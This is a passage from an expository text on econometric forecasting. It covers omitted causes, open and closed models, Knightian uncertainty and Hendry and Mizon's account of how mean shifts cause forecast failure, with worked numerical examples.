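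An economist with data on the suspected cause can add it to the model and test whether its coefficient is zero, provided the larger model is statistically adequate. Spanos shows that judging by how much the slope on x changes, as many textbooks suggest, can mislead. In one of his examples, the slope is 0.796 before adding the new variables and 0.802 afterwards. This small change is compatible with very different conclusions about x. If the standard error of the second estimate is 1.2, the effect of x can no longer be distinguished from zero, but if it is 0.010, the data support a strong effect.

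A pattern in the residuals can help a forecaster detect an omitted cause. Suppose that v persists, with a correlation of 0.8 between one month and the next, while advertising and e vary independently over time. The residual v + e then has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous month's residual. A forecaster who sees this has good reason to suspect a persistent omitted cause, and can add 0.4 times the last residual to the next forecast, which lowers the error variance from 2 to about 1.7. But the residuals include only v, the part of z that is unrelated to advertising, because the slope already includes the effect of the rest. The second firm's residuals would show the same pattern, even though its slope has no bias. If z were exactly 0.5x, the residuals would not include any part of the omitted cause.

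A pattern also does not identify the cause. It may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relation, or from a coefficient that has changed. Spanos therefore treats a pattern as good grounds for suspecting a missing variable only after repeated attempts to describe the same data better have failed. Such a clue led Tinbergen to add a variable to his explanation of American share prices between 1919 and 1932. Dividends and interest rates could not explain the prices, and he got a satisfactory fit only by adding the rate at which prices had risen some months earlier. The better fit supports including past price rises, but it does not show whether they caused the later ones or reflected something else that lasted several months.

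Omitted trends are especially misleading. If sales rise because the population is growing, almost any other series that rises over the same years will improve the fit. Spanos warns that such a variable is likely to appear statistically significant even if it has no effect, because it stands in for the missing trend. Tinbergen sometimes added a trend term, which he called a "catch-all" for causes that change slowly and smoothly. Keynes disliked this because a trend term could hide that the rest of the explanation was wrong. A model with such a term may still forecast well as long as the slow causes keep changing at the same pace.

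Comparing sub-periods, as Keynes proposed, can reveal a change that the size of the residuals may not. If shops stopped responding to advertising halfway through the firm's records, the slope would be about 1.5 in the first half and 1 in the second. The economist would see that advertising had become a weaker guide to sales, though its direct effect had stayed at 1 throughout. He would need the data on shops to discover that the shops had changed and not the customers. If the link between advertising and shops had held at 0.5 in both halves, the two slopes would agree, and the comparison would not reveal that the model omitted shops.

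## What open and closed models mean

Economists who object to leaving causes such as the port in a random term often say that their colleagues' models are closed, while the economy is open. Other people use both words in different senses, and a model can be open in one sense and closed in another.

### Four meanings

In forecasting econometrics, a model is open if it takes some variables from outside and closed if it has an equation for every variable. The small model of the firm's sales is open because it has no equation for export orders z. To forecast sales three months ahead, the forecaster needs a forecast of z from elsewhere, and any mistake in it carries over to the sales forecast. Adding the equation z(t) = 2 + v(t), where v is random with a mean of 0, closes the model.

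Tony Lawson, a Cambridge economist, applies "open" and "closed" to the world rather than to models. As a critical realist, he thinks science should look for the mechanisms beneath events and not only for patterns among them. He calls a system closed if it has regularities of the form "whenever X, then Y", including those that hold only with a certain probability. Such regularities need two conditions. The intrinsic condition is that the things inside the system keep the same make-up, so the same cause always has the same effect. The extrinsic condition is that outside influences are absent or have a constant effect.

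An experimenter can often arrange both conditions in a laboratory. For the firm, the extrinsic condition fails if the port closes. The intrinsic condition fails if customers switch to subscriptions, so that more than half of one month's sales carry over to the next. Frydman and Goldberg (2012), in *Change and Expectations in Macroeconomic Models*, quote Lawson's view that the regularities economists would need are "rather rare even in the natural realm".

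Roman Frydman and Michael Goldberg also criticize closed models, but they use a different test. They ask whether a model specifies in advance how its structure may change. Structure here means the list of causes, their coefficients and how the causes behave over time. In *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance Theory* (Frydman and Goldberg, 2015), they call a model "determinate" if a probabilistic or other quantitative rule covers every such change. A model with constant coefficients is the simplest case, since its rule is that nothing changes. The test does not depend on whether export orders have their own equation.

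The fourth meaning comes from system dynamics, a method of simulating feedback that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. A system dynamics model has a closed boundary if the behaviour that the modeller wants to explain arises from feedback among the variables inside it. Goods and people may still cross the boundary. The small model does not have a closed boundary, because its ups and downs come from outside orders and random shocks. But suppose that strong sales slow down deliveries, and that foreign customers respond by ordering less two months later:

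z(t) = 2 − 0.8·[y(t−2) − 4]

If a single surprise raises sales by 1, they are 0.5 above normal one month later, 0.55 below normal after two months and 0.59 above normal after five. The feedback between sales and orders produces a cycle of about five months.

The table classifies four versions of the sales model. For Lawson, the entry refers to the kind of system that the equations describe.

| Version of the sales model | Econometrics | Lawson | Frydman and Goldberg | System dynamics |
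|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export orders come from outside | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Export orders have the equation z = 2 + v | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Export orders respond to past sales | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Orders follow z = 2 + v, but the coefficient of 0.5 may shift at times and to values that the model does not specify | Closed | Open | Open | Open |

### The argument against closed models

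The argument most relevant to random disturbances uses "closed" in Frydman and Goldberg's sense, which is the sense used from here on unless another is named. The argument builds on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which has probabilities that people can know, as in roulette, and what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be reduced to such probabilities. Frydman and Tabor (2022), in *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, quote Knight's reason for thinking that business involves this uncertainty: if all change followed invariable and universally known laws, people could foresee it, and nobody would make a profit or a loss.

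The argument runs as follows:

1. The structure of an economy changes at times and in ways that nobody can specify beforehand.
2. A single probability distribution for all periods, past and future, requires someone to specify beforehand which changes may occur and how likely they are.
3. Therefore no such distribution describes these changes, and a random term drawn from one cannot stand for them.

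### Whether anyone can specify the changes

Frydman and Goldberg rely partly on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that if human knowledge grows, nobody can anticipate today what people will know only tomorrow. Firms invent products and investors find new ways to forecast, and both change how the economy works. There is also evidence that measured relations change. In *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty — Part 2*, Frydman's co-author Morten Nyboe Tabor cites a finding by Inoue, Rossi and Wang that the slope of the Phillips curve, which relates unemployment to inflation, fell by 68 per cent over two decades and began to recover around the time of the pandemic.

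Neither point quite establishes the premise. Popper's argument is about knowledge, and new knowledge may transform one industry while barely changing the demand for wheat. Economists who discover afterwards that a coefficient changed have not shown that nobody could have given sensible odds on the change beforehand.

Haavelmo had a more basic objection to sweeping claims such as "In economic life there are no constant laws," which he thought too pessimistic and probably meaningless. To test this claim, an economist would have to consider every experiment that might interest economists and every possible economic theory. Nobody can define either class, so no number of failed attempts to find a law would establish that there are none.

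Haavelmo defined constancy for a single relation. The economist needs an equation, a disturbance with stated properties, and a rule for measuring each variable separately. He puts the measured values into the equation and calculates the remainder. The relation is constant if the remainder always has the properties the theory assigned to the disturbance. Economists can therefore test Frydman and Goldberg's premise one equation at a time, and only for the past. The general claim that nobody will ever foresee the next change is as hard to test as the sentence Haavelmo rejected.

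An economist who uses constant coefficients may also accept the premise and reply that his model is an approximation for one period, such as the decades of low inflation before the pandemic. In *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, Tabor accepts that this defence is coherent but complains that economists who rely on it rarely check whether the coefficients were constant in the period they chose. If they do not check, they may explain persistent deviations with a new friction or shock when the cause was a change in structure.

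### Probabilities for breaks

Econometricians have long had models in which the structure changes. In a Markov-switching model, which James Hamilton developed in the late 1980s, the economy is always in one of a few regimes, each with its own coefficients, and it moves between them with fixed probabilities. One probability distribution therefore covers breaks whose dates are unknown. Suppose an open port has a 2 per cent chance of closing in any month, a closed port has a 50 per cent chance of reopening, and a closure lowers monthly sales by 3. The forecaster subtracts 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 from next month's forecast if the port is open now, and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if it is closed. In the long run, the port will be closed in about 4 per cent of months.

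Frydman and Goldberg still count such a model as closed, because it allows only for regimes that the economist has named. If a foreign government bans the firm's product, the model has no regime for the ban, so it will treat the lost sales as a port closure or a long run of bad luck and keep forecasting a recovery.

A closed model does not have to list its regimes, however. Tabor points out that even if every shift brought a value that had never occurred before, the change would still be foreseeable in probabilistic terms, provided the new values were drawn from an unchanging distribution. With enough shifts on record, a forecaster could estimate that distribution. The premise that a single distribution requires advance specification is therefore correct, but the specification can be quite loose. To rule out this kind of model as well, a critic has to claim that the distribution of the shifts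 is unknowable. Shifts are usually too rare for the data to support or refute that claim with any confidence.

### The Bayesian reply

Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who did most to found modern Bayesian statistics, would have objected to the conclusion for another reason. They regarded a probability as a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets the person will accept. On this view, a forecaster can attach a probability to anything, including the chance that something she has not thought of will halve the firm's sales next year. If her betting odds break the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that she loses whatever happens. Bayesians therefore want her to apply those rules to every uncertainty.

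In *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty — Part 1*, Tabor accepts that people can make probabilistic predictions about unforeseeable changes, but he calls these predictions "ultimately guesses" because nobody can objectively know when the change will come or what it will do. The disagreement is therefore about how far to trust a probability when there is little or no record to base it on.

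The port example shows how little a record may contribute to an estimate of the chance of a closure. Suppose one forecaster puts the monthly chance at 2 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. The probability of 60 months without a closure is 30 per cent if the first is right and 94 per cent if the second is. After such a run, a Bayesian who initially thought the two equally credible would favour the lower figure by about three to one. Her average probability of a closure would be 0.56 per cent a month, and that figure would depend mostly on her initial beliefs.

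Whether she averages the two figures or keeps them apart can affect decisions. Suppose a closure would last a month and cost the firm £300,000, and an insurer offers full cover for £3,000 a month. The Bayesian expects to lose about £1,700 a month without insurance, so she declines if she cares only about average profit. Some economists who study Knightian uncertainty prefer to keep a set of probabilities and judge each action by the worst of them, a rule known as multiple-priors utility. Under this rule, the firm assumes a 2 per cent chance of closure, which gives an expected loss of £6,000 a month, so it buys the insurance. Frydman, Johansen and colleagues (2021) use a version of this rule for investors in *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty*.

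A random term can represent unforeseeable changes if its distribution expresses what the forecaster believes, but not if the distribution only summarises errors from before the change. The conclusion that a random term cannot represent such changes is therefore too strong.

### Leaving a model partly open

A model whose structure could change in any way at any time would be compatible with any data. Frydman and Goldberg concede that without some constraint on structural change, an economist's models have no implications for data over time. The openness of the economy made Lawson pessimistic about mathematical models, but Frydman and Goldberg want to keep the models and constrain them less. They quote the economist Sheila Dow, who holds that openness has degrees, depending on which conditions for closure fail and by how much.

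Their own approach, imperfect knowledge economics, restricts the size or direction of a change without giving it a probability. Suppose that a share price y equals β·x, where x is the company's earnings and β is the multiple that investors will pay for them. The change in price from one period to the next has two parts:

y(t+1) − y(t) = β(t)·[x(t+1) − x(t)] + [β(t+1) − β(t)]·x(t+1)

The first part is the effect of earnings news at the old multiple, and the second is the effect of the change in the multiple. Frydman and Goldberg call structural change "moderate" when the second is smaller in size than the first.

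If earnings rise from 10 to 11 and the old multiple is 20, the news is worth 20. Moderate change then means the new multiple lies between about 18.2 and 21.8, which puts the new price between 200 and 240. The old price was 200, so the model predicts a rise but not its size. If the multiple fell to 17, the price would drop to 187. That change in the multiple would not be moderate, and the model would make no prediction.

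Frydman and Goldberg assume that moderate change lasts for long intervals, but they do not specify when an interval begins or ends, even in terms of probability. This makes the model hard to refute, because when earnings rise and the price falls, an economist can always say that an interval has just ended. Some evidence would still count against the assumption that intervals are long, such as prices and earnings moving together no more often than chance. Frydman and Goldberg report that a model of currency markets built this way, which they worked on with Søren Johansen and Katarina Juselius, accounted for swings in exchange rates significantly better than rational-expectations models did.

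### The Knight–Muth hypothesis

In more recent work, Frydman and Tabor use fixed bounds in place of moderate change. They call their approach the Knight–Muth hypothesis, after Knight and John Muth, who proposed the theory of rational expectations in 1961. The 2022 version has two equations:

inflation(t) = ω(t) + β·[F(t) − ω(t)] + κ·gap(t)

gap(t) = φ(t)·gap(t−1) + η(t)

F(t) is the inflation people expect for the next quarter, and the gap is how far output is from its trend. The shock η is random, while β and κ are constants. The level of inflation, ω, and the persistence of the gap, φ, can shift. The model is closed in the econometric sense because it has equations for both inflation and the gap.

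Frydman and Tabor impose three constraints. ω and φ stay constant between occasional shifts. They always lie within fixed intervals. People's estimates of ω and φ, on which their expectations depend, lie within the same intervals and not too far from the current true values. The model does not specify when the next shift will come or which value in the interval it will bring. People may also revise their estimates in anticipation of a shift. For this reason, as Tabor explains in *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty — Part 3*, even fully informed and rational people will generally make systematic errors.

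The result is a range of forecasts. When the gap is positive, the lowest forecast of next quarter's inflation is

ω + [κφ/(1 − βφ)]·gap

with ω and φ at their lower bounds, and the highest has both at their upper bounds. As an illustration, let ω lie between 1 and 4 per cent and φ between 0.5 and 0.9, with κ = 0.1, β = 0.99 and a gap of 2. The forecasts then run from about 1.2 to 5.7 per cent, and the model treats none of them as more likely than another. If the economist shrinks both intervals to single points, one forecast remains and the model becomes an ordinary rational-expectations model.

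The fixed intervals are in tension with the argument that led to them. If nobody can specify how the structure will change, it is hard to see how an economist can know that φ will always stay below 1. But Frydman and Tabor need some such limit, because without it the model would again imply nothing.

Frydman and Tabor tested the approach on quarterly American inflation from 1969 to early 2022. With constant coefficients, 0.895 of any deviation of inflation from its average carried over to the next quarter, and the residuals failed every test. When they allowed for shifts, the residuals passed, and only 0.525 of a deviation carried over from 1975 to early 2020. If inflation is 2 points above its usual level, the constant model implies that 1.3 points of this will remain after a year, while the estimate that allows for shifts implies 0.15.

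These results are strong evidence against constant coefficients, but weaker evidence for unforeseeable change. Frydman and Tabor say that the shifts appear not to recur, but some of their estimates are too close together to tell whether a value has recurred. For example, persistence was 0.755 before a one-quarter jump in 1974 and 0.803 just after it, with standard errors of 0.079 and 0.069. A "regime" that lasts a single quarter is also hard to distinguish from one unusually large shock. Persistence takes eight values over the sample, far too few to show whether they came from an unchanging distribution.

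Some estimates are inconsistent with the model. Persistence should lie between 0 and 1, but the estimate was −1.649 for two quarters of 2020 and 1.034 from 2021 to early 2022. The model also implies that inflation and people's forecasts of it should have the same persistence in every subperiod. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, the persistence of the forecasts was 0.833 from 1988 onwards, well above the 0.525 for inflation. The average levels fit better. Forecasts varied around 2.1 per cent from 1991, while inflation varied around 2.5 per cent until 2007 and 1.7 per cent after that.

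A later test looks at forecast errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found in 2015 that when professional forecasters raised their inflation forecasts, inflation tended to exceed even the raised forecasts. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes how he and Frydman split the data into periods. The coefficient linking errors to revisions was 1.117 in the 1970s (standard error 0.595) and 0.072 from 1980 to 2019 (standard error 0.139). The difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the split alone does not establish a shift. A search for breaks at any date gave clearer results, with a significantly positive coefficient only from 1972 to early 1974.

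Joshua Stillwagon, who has also worked on this regression with Frydman, published a similar test in 2026, which Tabor presents as support in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch — May 2026*. Stillwagon also found breaks, using the average forecasts from the same survey up to 2016. But he found that forecasters revised too little only after 1999, when Frydman and Tabor found no significant link. Both results count against a constant coefficient, but they differ, even with decades of hindsight, on when the pattern held.

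Shifting errors can also be explained without unforeseeable change. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, by Hajdini and Kurmann, shows that switching between known regimes is enough to make the errors of rational, fully informed forecasters predictable within each regime. This happens in the port model. In months when the port stays open, sales average 0.06 above the forecast because the forecaster allowed for a possible closure. In months when the port stays closed, sales average 1.5 below the forecast. The errors average zero only across all months.

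Hajdini and Kurmann devised a test of rational expectations that allows for such regimes and applied it to a model of the American economy with shifts in monetary policy. The test did not decisively reject rational expectations. But the model's expectations generally differed from those in the surveys, so known regimes do not fully explain the forecasts either.

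## How a shift in an omitted cause produces forecast failure

A forecaster who gives a port closure the right probability will make errors that average zero in the long run. Changes she has not allowed for can do more harm by causing forecast failure, where the errors are systematically larger than the model's stated uncertainty. The Oxford econometrician David Hendry, working mainly with Michael Clements and Grayham Mizon, has spent decades studying which changes cause forecast failure. They concluded that these changes are mostly mean shifts, which an omitted cause can produce even after years of doing no harm.

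### Three kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish three kinds of unpredictability. Intrinsic unpredictability is the randomness of a draw from a known distribution. In the small model of a firm's monthly sales, the random term e lies outside the range from −2 to 2 in about 5 per cent of months, but nobody can predict which ones. Instance unpredictability is the chance of an extreme draw from a fat-tailed distribution. With such a distribution, e might stay close to zero for years and then reach 8.

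Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution shifts by an unexpected amount and at an unexpected time. The Oxford Martin School gives the example of a dice player who does not know that a cheat is using a magnet to make sixes more likely. The player may correctly calculate that the chance of three sixes in a row with fair dice is 1 in 216, but the magnet makes the actual chance higher.

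Only a shift is likely to cause a run of large errors in one direction. Suppose e is 8 in March. The forecaster has seen the March figure when she forecasts April, so her forecast already includes the 4 that carries over, and her April error depends only on what is new in April. Suppose instead that average export orders z rise from 2 to 5, and that her model omits z and keeps its constant of 2. From then on, her errors have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The chance of six positive errors in a row rises from 1.6 per cent to about 90 per cent.

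Hendry recalls that during the financial crisis, investment managers complained of several successive events many standard deviations from past averages. Independent extreme draws are a poor explanation. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a draw at least 10 standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. But if the mean itself has moved that far, outcomes that far from the old mean are ordinary.

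Whether an event counts as an extreme draw or a shift can depend on what the forecaster is measuring. If a share price falls by 30 per cent in a day and stays down, the daily change has had one extreme draw, but the level of the price has shifted. Someone who forecasts daily changes makes one large error, while someone who expects the price to return to its old average makes many. Long disasters are also hard to classify. Hendry and Mizon's examples of rare extreme events include 84 collapses in consumption, which Robert Barro counted in 21 countries over about 150 years. In each, consumption per person fell by more than 10 per cent. The collapses were mainly due to wars and lasted about three and a half years on average, so many would have looked like temporary shifts to anyone making annual forecasts.

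### The step that fails in the proof

Hendry proves that omitting a cause need not bias a forecast. In his proof, the forecast is g(J), the average outcome given the forecaster's information J. The last step is that the mean of the outcome, given J, is also g(J).

After a shift, g has an old and a new version. The forecaster can only estimate the old one, because all her data come from the old distribution. The next outcome comes from the new distribution, so the last step of the proof fails and

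average error given J = g_new(J) − g_old(J)

In the small model, J is last month's sales. If average orders have risen to 5, the average error is [5 + 0.5·y(t−1)] − [2 + 0.5·y(t−1)] = 3.

The rest of the proof still holds. The average outcome given all the information, f(I), is 0.5·y(t−1) + z both before and after the shift, so a forecaster with the order book still makes unbiased forecasts. A forecaster without it now has a squared bias of 9 as well as a variance of 2, so the order book reduces the mean squared error from 11 to 1. Before the shift, it reduced the error from 2 to 1.

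Whether a relation breaks thus depends partly on the model. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) makes this point about structural breaks in general. Here, both equations describe the same sales, but the constant jumps from 2 to 5 in the equation without export orders, while the equation with them keeps the same coefficients throughout.

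### Where forecast errors come from

Clements and Hendry divide forecast error into seven main sources and ask whether each one averages to zero. Sources that do not average to zero create bias, and the others only add variance. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, give the full breakdown for an equation like the firm's, with one lagged value and one omitted variable.

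Let a be the coefficient on last month's sales and L the long-run average level of sales. A star marks the value of either one after a break. In the small model, a is 0.5 and L is 4. The table covers a forecast one month ahead from the model without z.

| Source of the error | Bias | Extra variance | Example from the sales model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average level of sales shifts | (1 − a*)·(L* − L) | None | Average orders rise from 2 to 5, so L* is 10: bias of 3 |
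| The coefficient a changes | None, apart from any effect on L | (a* − a)² times the variance of sales | 0.5 becomes 0.75: variance of 0.17 |
| The model already has the wrong average level | Yes | None | An old, unnoticed shift has left the constant at 2.5 instead of 2: bias of −0.5 |
| The model already has the wrong coefficient | None | Yes | 0.4 instead of 0.5: variance of 0.03 |
| The latest sales figure is inaccurate | Only if the inaccuracies do not average zero | Yes | Figures too low by 1 on average: bias of 0.5 |
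| Estimates from a limited sample | Almost none | Small | 60 months of data: variance of about 0.07 |
| The omitted variable varies around its current mean | None | Yes | Variance of 1 |
| The random term e | None | Yes | Variance of 1 |

The table lists the omitted variable only as a source of variance, despite the bias of 3, because the breakdown measures z from its current mean. Any shift in that mean changes the average level of sales, so it belongs in the first row.

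A change in the coefficient can also cause both bias and extra variance. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while orders still average 2, the long-run level of sales rises from 4 to 2/0.25 = 8. The bias in the first row is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, in addition to the extra variance in the second row.

Working backwards from an error to its sources is much harder, because there are too many possible combinations of sources to identify the right one from a few bad forecasts. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, list 19 terms for a model in which the forecaster includes z and has to forecast it. They put the number of ways to combine these terms at about 330 quadrillion, but that figure counts every ordering of the same terms separately. If order is ignored, there are 524,287 combinations.

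### Comparing forecasts with and without z

In the same paper, Hendry and Mizon compare a forecaster who omits an exogenous variable with one who includes it and knows its future values. They let every coefficient and mean shift just before the forecast. The two biases differ by a single term:

bias without z = bias with z known + γ·(m* − m)

Here γ is the coefficient on z before the break, m is the old mean of z, and m* is its new mean. If the mean of z stays the same, omitting z adds no bias, whatever else changes.

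When average orders rise from 2 to 5, average sales in the first month are 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7. The forecaster who omits z predicts 4 on average, which is 3 too low. In the second month, sales average 8.5 and her forecast averages 5.5. Average sales keep rising towards 10 and her average forecast towards 7, so the gap stays at 3 until she changes the model. A forecaster who knows z predicts 0.5·y(t−1) + z and has no bias at any stage.

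The gap stays at 3 because she starts each forecast from the latest sales figure. If she instead forecast several months ahead from the last figure before the shift, her average error would be 3 for the first month, 4.5 for the second and 5.25 for the third, and it would approach 6 as she forecast further ahead.

While average orders stay at 2, the coefficient on last month's sales could rise from 0.5 to 0.75, perhaps because more customers have started placing repeat orders. With z known, the forecast is 0.5·y(t−1) + z, and the error is 0.25·y(t−1) + e. Since sales averaged 4 before the change, the first forecast has a bias of 1. The forecaster without z has an error of 0.25·y(t−1) + (z − 2) + e, which varies more but also averages 1. As sales climb towards 8, the bias rises to 1.25 in the second month and eventually to 2 for both forecasters, even if one of them knows the orders for every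 future month.

The bias depends on the level of sales, and so on the mean of z. If z averaged zero in the same equation, the outcome would also average zero. A change of 0.25 in the coefficient would then multiply a number that was negative as often as positive, so the errors would cancel out over time.

Hendry and Mizon illustrated this by simulating 100 observations from two equations, each with a coefficient of 0.5 on its own previous value, a coefficient of 1 on an exogenous variable z, and a random term with a variance of 1. They raised the first equation's coefficient on its previous value from 0.5 to 0.75 and made five forecasts, each one period ahead. When z had a mean of 0 and there was no constant, the outcomes stayed within the forecast intervals despite the change. When z had a mean of 5, the forecasts failed, and they failed about as badly when the model included z and its known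 future values as when it omitted z. Giving the equation a constant of 5 instead had much the same effect. Linking the two equations made little difference.

In that design, the formula implies an average error of 2.5 in the first period and about 4.2 by the fifth, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the random term. The published graphs show a single random draw, so they illustrate the algebra but add little to it. None of these runs shifted the mean of z, so the result about omitting a variable whose mean shifts rests on the algebra, which is exact for equations of this form.

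Two shifts can also offset each other. Suppose the firm's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while average orders fall from 2 to 1. Sales still average 4, because 0.75 × 4 + 1 = 4. The forecaster without z predicts 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and has no bias. Her colleague knows that orders now average 1 but still uses the old coefficient, so he predicts 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which is worse than if he had known about neither change.

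In their 2012 paper, Hendry and Mizon ran a more extreme version. They cut the coefficient on the previous value from 0.8 to 0.4, raised the constant from 10 to 50, and left out a variable with a mean of 10. The average outcome was (10 + 10)/0.2 = 100 before the change and (50 + 10)/0.6 = 100 after it. The forecasts showed no sign of failure, although almost every part of the model was wrong. In another run, they included that variable, now with a mean of zero, and made the same cut to the coefficient but kept the constant at 10. The average outcome fell from 50 to about 17. The first forecast after the change would be too high by 20 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the random term.

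### When the forecaster has to forecast z as well

Few forecasters know next month's value of an outside variable z, so a model that includes z usually has to use forecasts of it. If only the mean of z has changed, using these forecasts gives a smaller bias than leaving z out if and only if they are, on average, closer to the new mean than the old mean is.

For the firm, the old mean of orders is 3 away from the new one, so including z reduces the bias in the sales forecast only if forecasts of orders average between 2 and 8. If they average 4, the bias falls from 3 to 1. If they average 2, because the forecaster of orders has not noticed the change either, the bias stays at 3. If the forecaster mistakes the rise for a passing boom and predicts a slump to follow, with orders of 1, the bias increases to 4.

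When the mean of z has not shifted, even accurate forecasts of z do not reduce the bias, though they may reduce the variance. Hendry and Mizon add that this holds even if past values of the outcome affect z. For example, foreign customers might order less after a month of slow deliveries.

### The recession of 2008 and its aftermath

In February 2008, the Bank of England expected British economic growth to slow. Output instead fell at an annual rate of 9 per cent, according to Hendry and Mizon. The Bank later replaced its main forecasting model with COMPASS, a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model. Economists derive such models from assumptions about how households and firms plan ahead.

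COMPASS dates from 2011, so nobody used it to forecast the recession at the time. Fawcett, Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating UK point and density forecasts from an estimated DSGE model*, reconstructed what it would have forecast in each quarter from 2000 to early 2013, using the data then available. They compared the results with the Bank's published forecasts and with a weighted average of purely statistical models. None of the three predicted the depth of the recession or the sluggish growth that followed. All three became much less accurate after the crisis, and COMPASS's GDP forecasts deteriorated most. Boneva, Fawcett and colleagues (2019) report the same pattern in the journal version, *Forecasting the UK economy*. The result is more damaging because the designers of COMPASS knew about the crisis when they built it.

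Hendry points out that COMPASS forecast rising growth while output was falling sharply. He attributes this to equilibrium correction, a feature of most econometric forecasting models that moves forecasts back towards a fixed average or trend after any disturbance. The small model's forecasts likewise move back towards sales of 4. This is an advantage while the average stays the same, but after the average has dropped, each forecast predicts a recovery that does not come.

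Fawcett and colleagues tested two explanations for the poor GDP forecasts. The Bank had based trend productivity growth in COMPASS on the twenty years before the crisis, and productivity growth then fell sharply. Replacing this fixed trend with a seven-year moving average improved the forecasts only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant. Adding a survey of outside forecasters' expectations for GDP growth improved them significantly. With the survey, the GDP forecasts from COMPASS after the crisis were about as good as the Bank's own at every horizon.

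The first result is only weak evidence against a shift in the productivity trend, because a seven-year average absorbs just a seventh of a shift after one year and less than a third after two. The second result supports the view that COMPASS lacked information about something changing quickly. The survey can't be used to identify what that was, because the forecasters who answered it had read the same news as everyone else.

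In a simpler exercise in 2012, Hendry and Mizon fitted a model of British GDP growth to the years from 1989 to 2007. The model forecasts each quarter's growth as 0.54 times the previous quarter's growth plus 1.2 percentage points, so its forecasts converge on 1.2/(1 − 0.54) = 2.6 per cent a year. If growth is −5 per cent in one quarter, the forecast for the next is 0.54 × (−5) + 1.2 = −1.5 per cent. If growth then stays at −5 per cent, that forecast will be 3.5 points too high, or 2.7 times the standard deviation of the model's past errors, and the following quarter's forecast will also be too high.

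The model had passed the usual tests on its residuals, but its forecasts from the start of 2008 to mid-2011 failed. Over the first five quarters, a version that starts from the latest growth rate and has no fixed average to return to had about half the root mean squared error, 0.062 compared with 0.122. The ratio is probably more reliable than the levels, because an error of 0.122 means missing by about 12 percentage points in a typical quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a worst outcome of minus 9 per cent.

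Dropping the fixed average halved the error, as one would expect if the average had shifted. But this evidence comes from one recession and one series, and growth recovered before the exercise ended. The five bad quarters could reflect a temporary shift in the mean or a disturbance that had become unusually persistent. The difference matters little when forecasting one quarter ahead.

Productivity is a clearer case because the change lasted. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and Hendry examine the five-year forecasts that the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, published twice a year after the crisis. The Office kept forecasting a return to the growth rate from before 2008, long after that growth had stopped, so its forecasts were repeatedly too high. Their root mean squared error was 3.63, on an index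 set to 100 in early 2009. A method that updates the trend from recent data reduced this to 1.21. The comparison slightly favours the method, because its developers published it in 2021, when the slowdown was already well known.

### Whether "mean shift" explains anything

A sceptic could object that calling these episodes mean shifts describes them without explaining them. If a model's forecasts always return to a fixed average and outcomes stay below that average for years, the average has moved, almost by definition. This doesn't tell an economist why British productivity stopped growing, and Castle and Hendry themselves write that the slower growth "remains unexplained".

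Hendry and Mizon concede part of this objection. In their 2012 paper, they show that different changes can look the same. In one simulation, the effect of z and the carry-over from the previous period both weaken. In another, the same two changes occur and the constant also falls by half. In both simulations, the average outcome falls from 50 to 17 along nearly the same path. Hendry and Mizon conclude that economists may not be able to tell which parameters changed until long after the failure. It also follows that a forecast failure alone does not show that a model was wrong about how the economy worked before the shift.

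Their account is still informative because it rules out other explanations. Forecasters often blame a run of bad forecasts on too little data, a wrong lag or a missing variable. According to the breakdown of errors, these faults mostly make the errors larger in both directions. They don't push the errors persistently in one direction unless they involve a wrong or shifting average. Economists can check this claim for particular models, as Hendry and Mizon did when they changed almost every parameter but kept the average at 100.

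A forecaster can also adjust for a shift without knowing its cause. Once the shift has happened, she can add an indicator variable, which is 0 before the shift and 1 after it, so that the old average no longer distorts her estimates. She can also use her recent errors to correct her forecasts, or she can forecast changes instead of levels. The better productivity forecasts required no theory of why productivity had slowed.

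Economists need the omitted cause to explain a shift. Hendry and Mizon argue that if a larger model would have had constant coefficients, the smaller model's breaks must be due to the information it omits. For the firm, that information is the order book, which shows that the constant rose from 2 to 5 because foreign customers were ordering more. But explaining the last shift may not help economists forecast the next one. Oil prices, for example, explain some past movements in inflation, but Hendry and Mizon consider them at least as hard to forecast as inflation.

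## When adding the missing cause improves a forecast

The firm with an order book can add export orders to its sales equation and improve its forecast immediately. Most omitted causes are harder to include, because the forecaster has to name the cause, measure its past values, estimate its effect and forecast its future values. Any of these steps can fail. Business confidence, for example, is hard to measure. If a port stayed open for 60 months, the forecaster has no data from those months for estimating the effect of a closure. Oil prices are easy to measure, but forecasting them is difficult.

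### The cost of estimating one more effect

Even a genuine cause can make forecasts worse, because an estimate from a limited sample is never exactly right. Suppose that

y = γz + e

where z and e are independent, have means of zero and variances of ω² and σ², and keep the same distributions over time. The forecaster has T past observations and knows the next value of z.

1. If she leaves z out, she forecasts zero. Her error is γz + e, and its average square is σ² + γ²ω².
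2. If she includes z, she uses an estimate g in place of γ, so her error is (γ − g)z + e.
3. The variance of g is about σ²/(Tω²). Multiplying this by ω², the average of z², gives σ²/T, so her average squared error is about σ² + σ²/T.
4. Including z therefore improves the forecast only if γ²ω² is greater than σ²/T.

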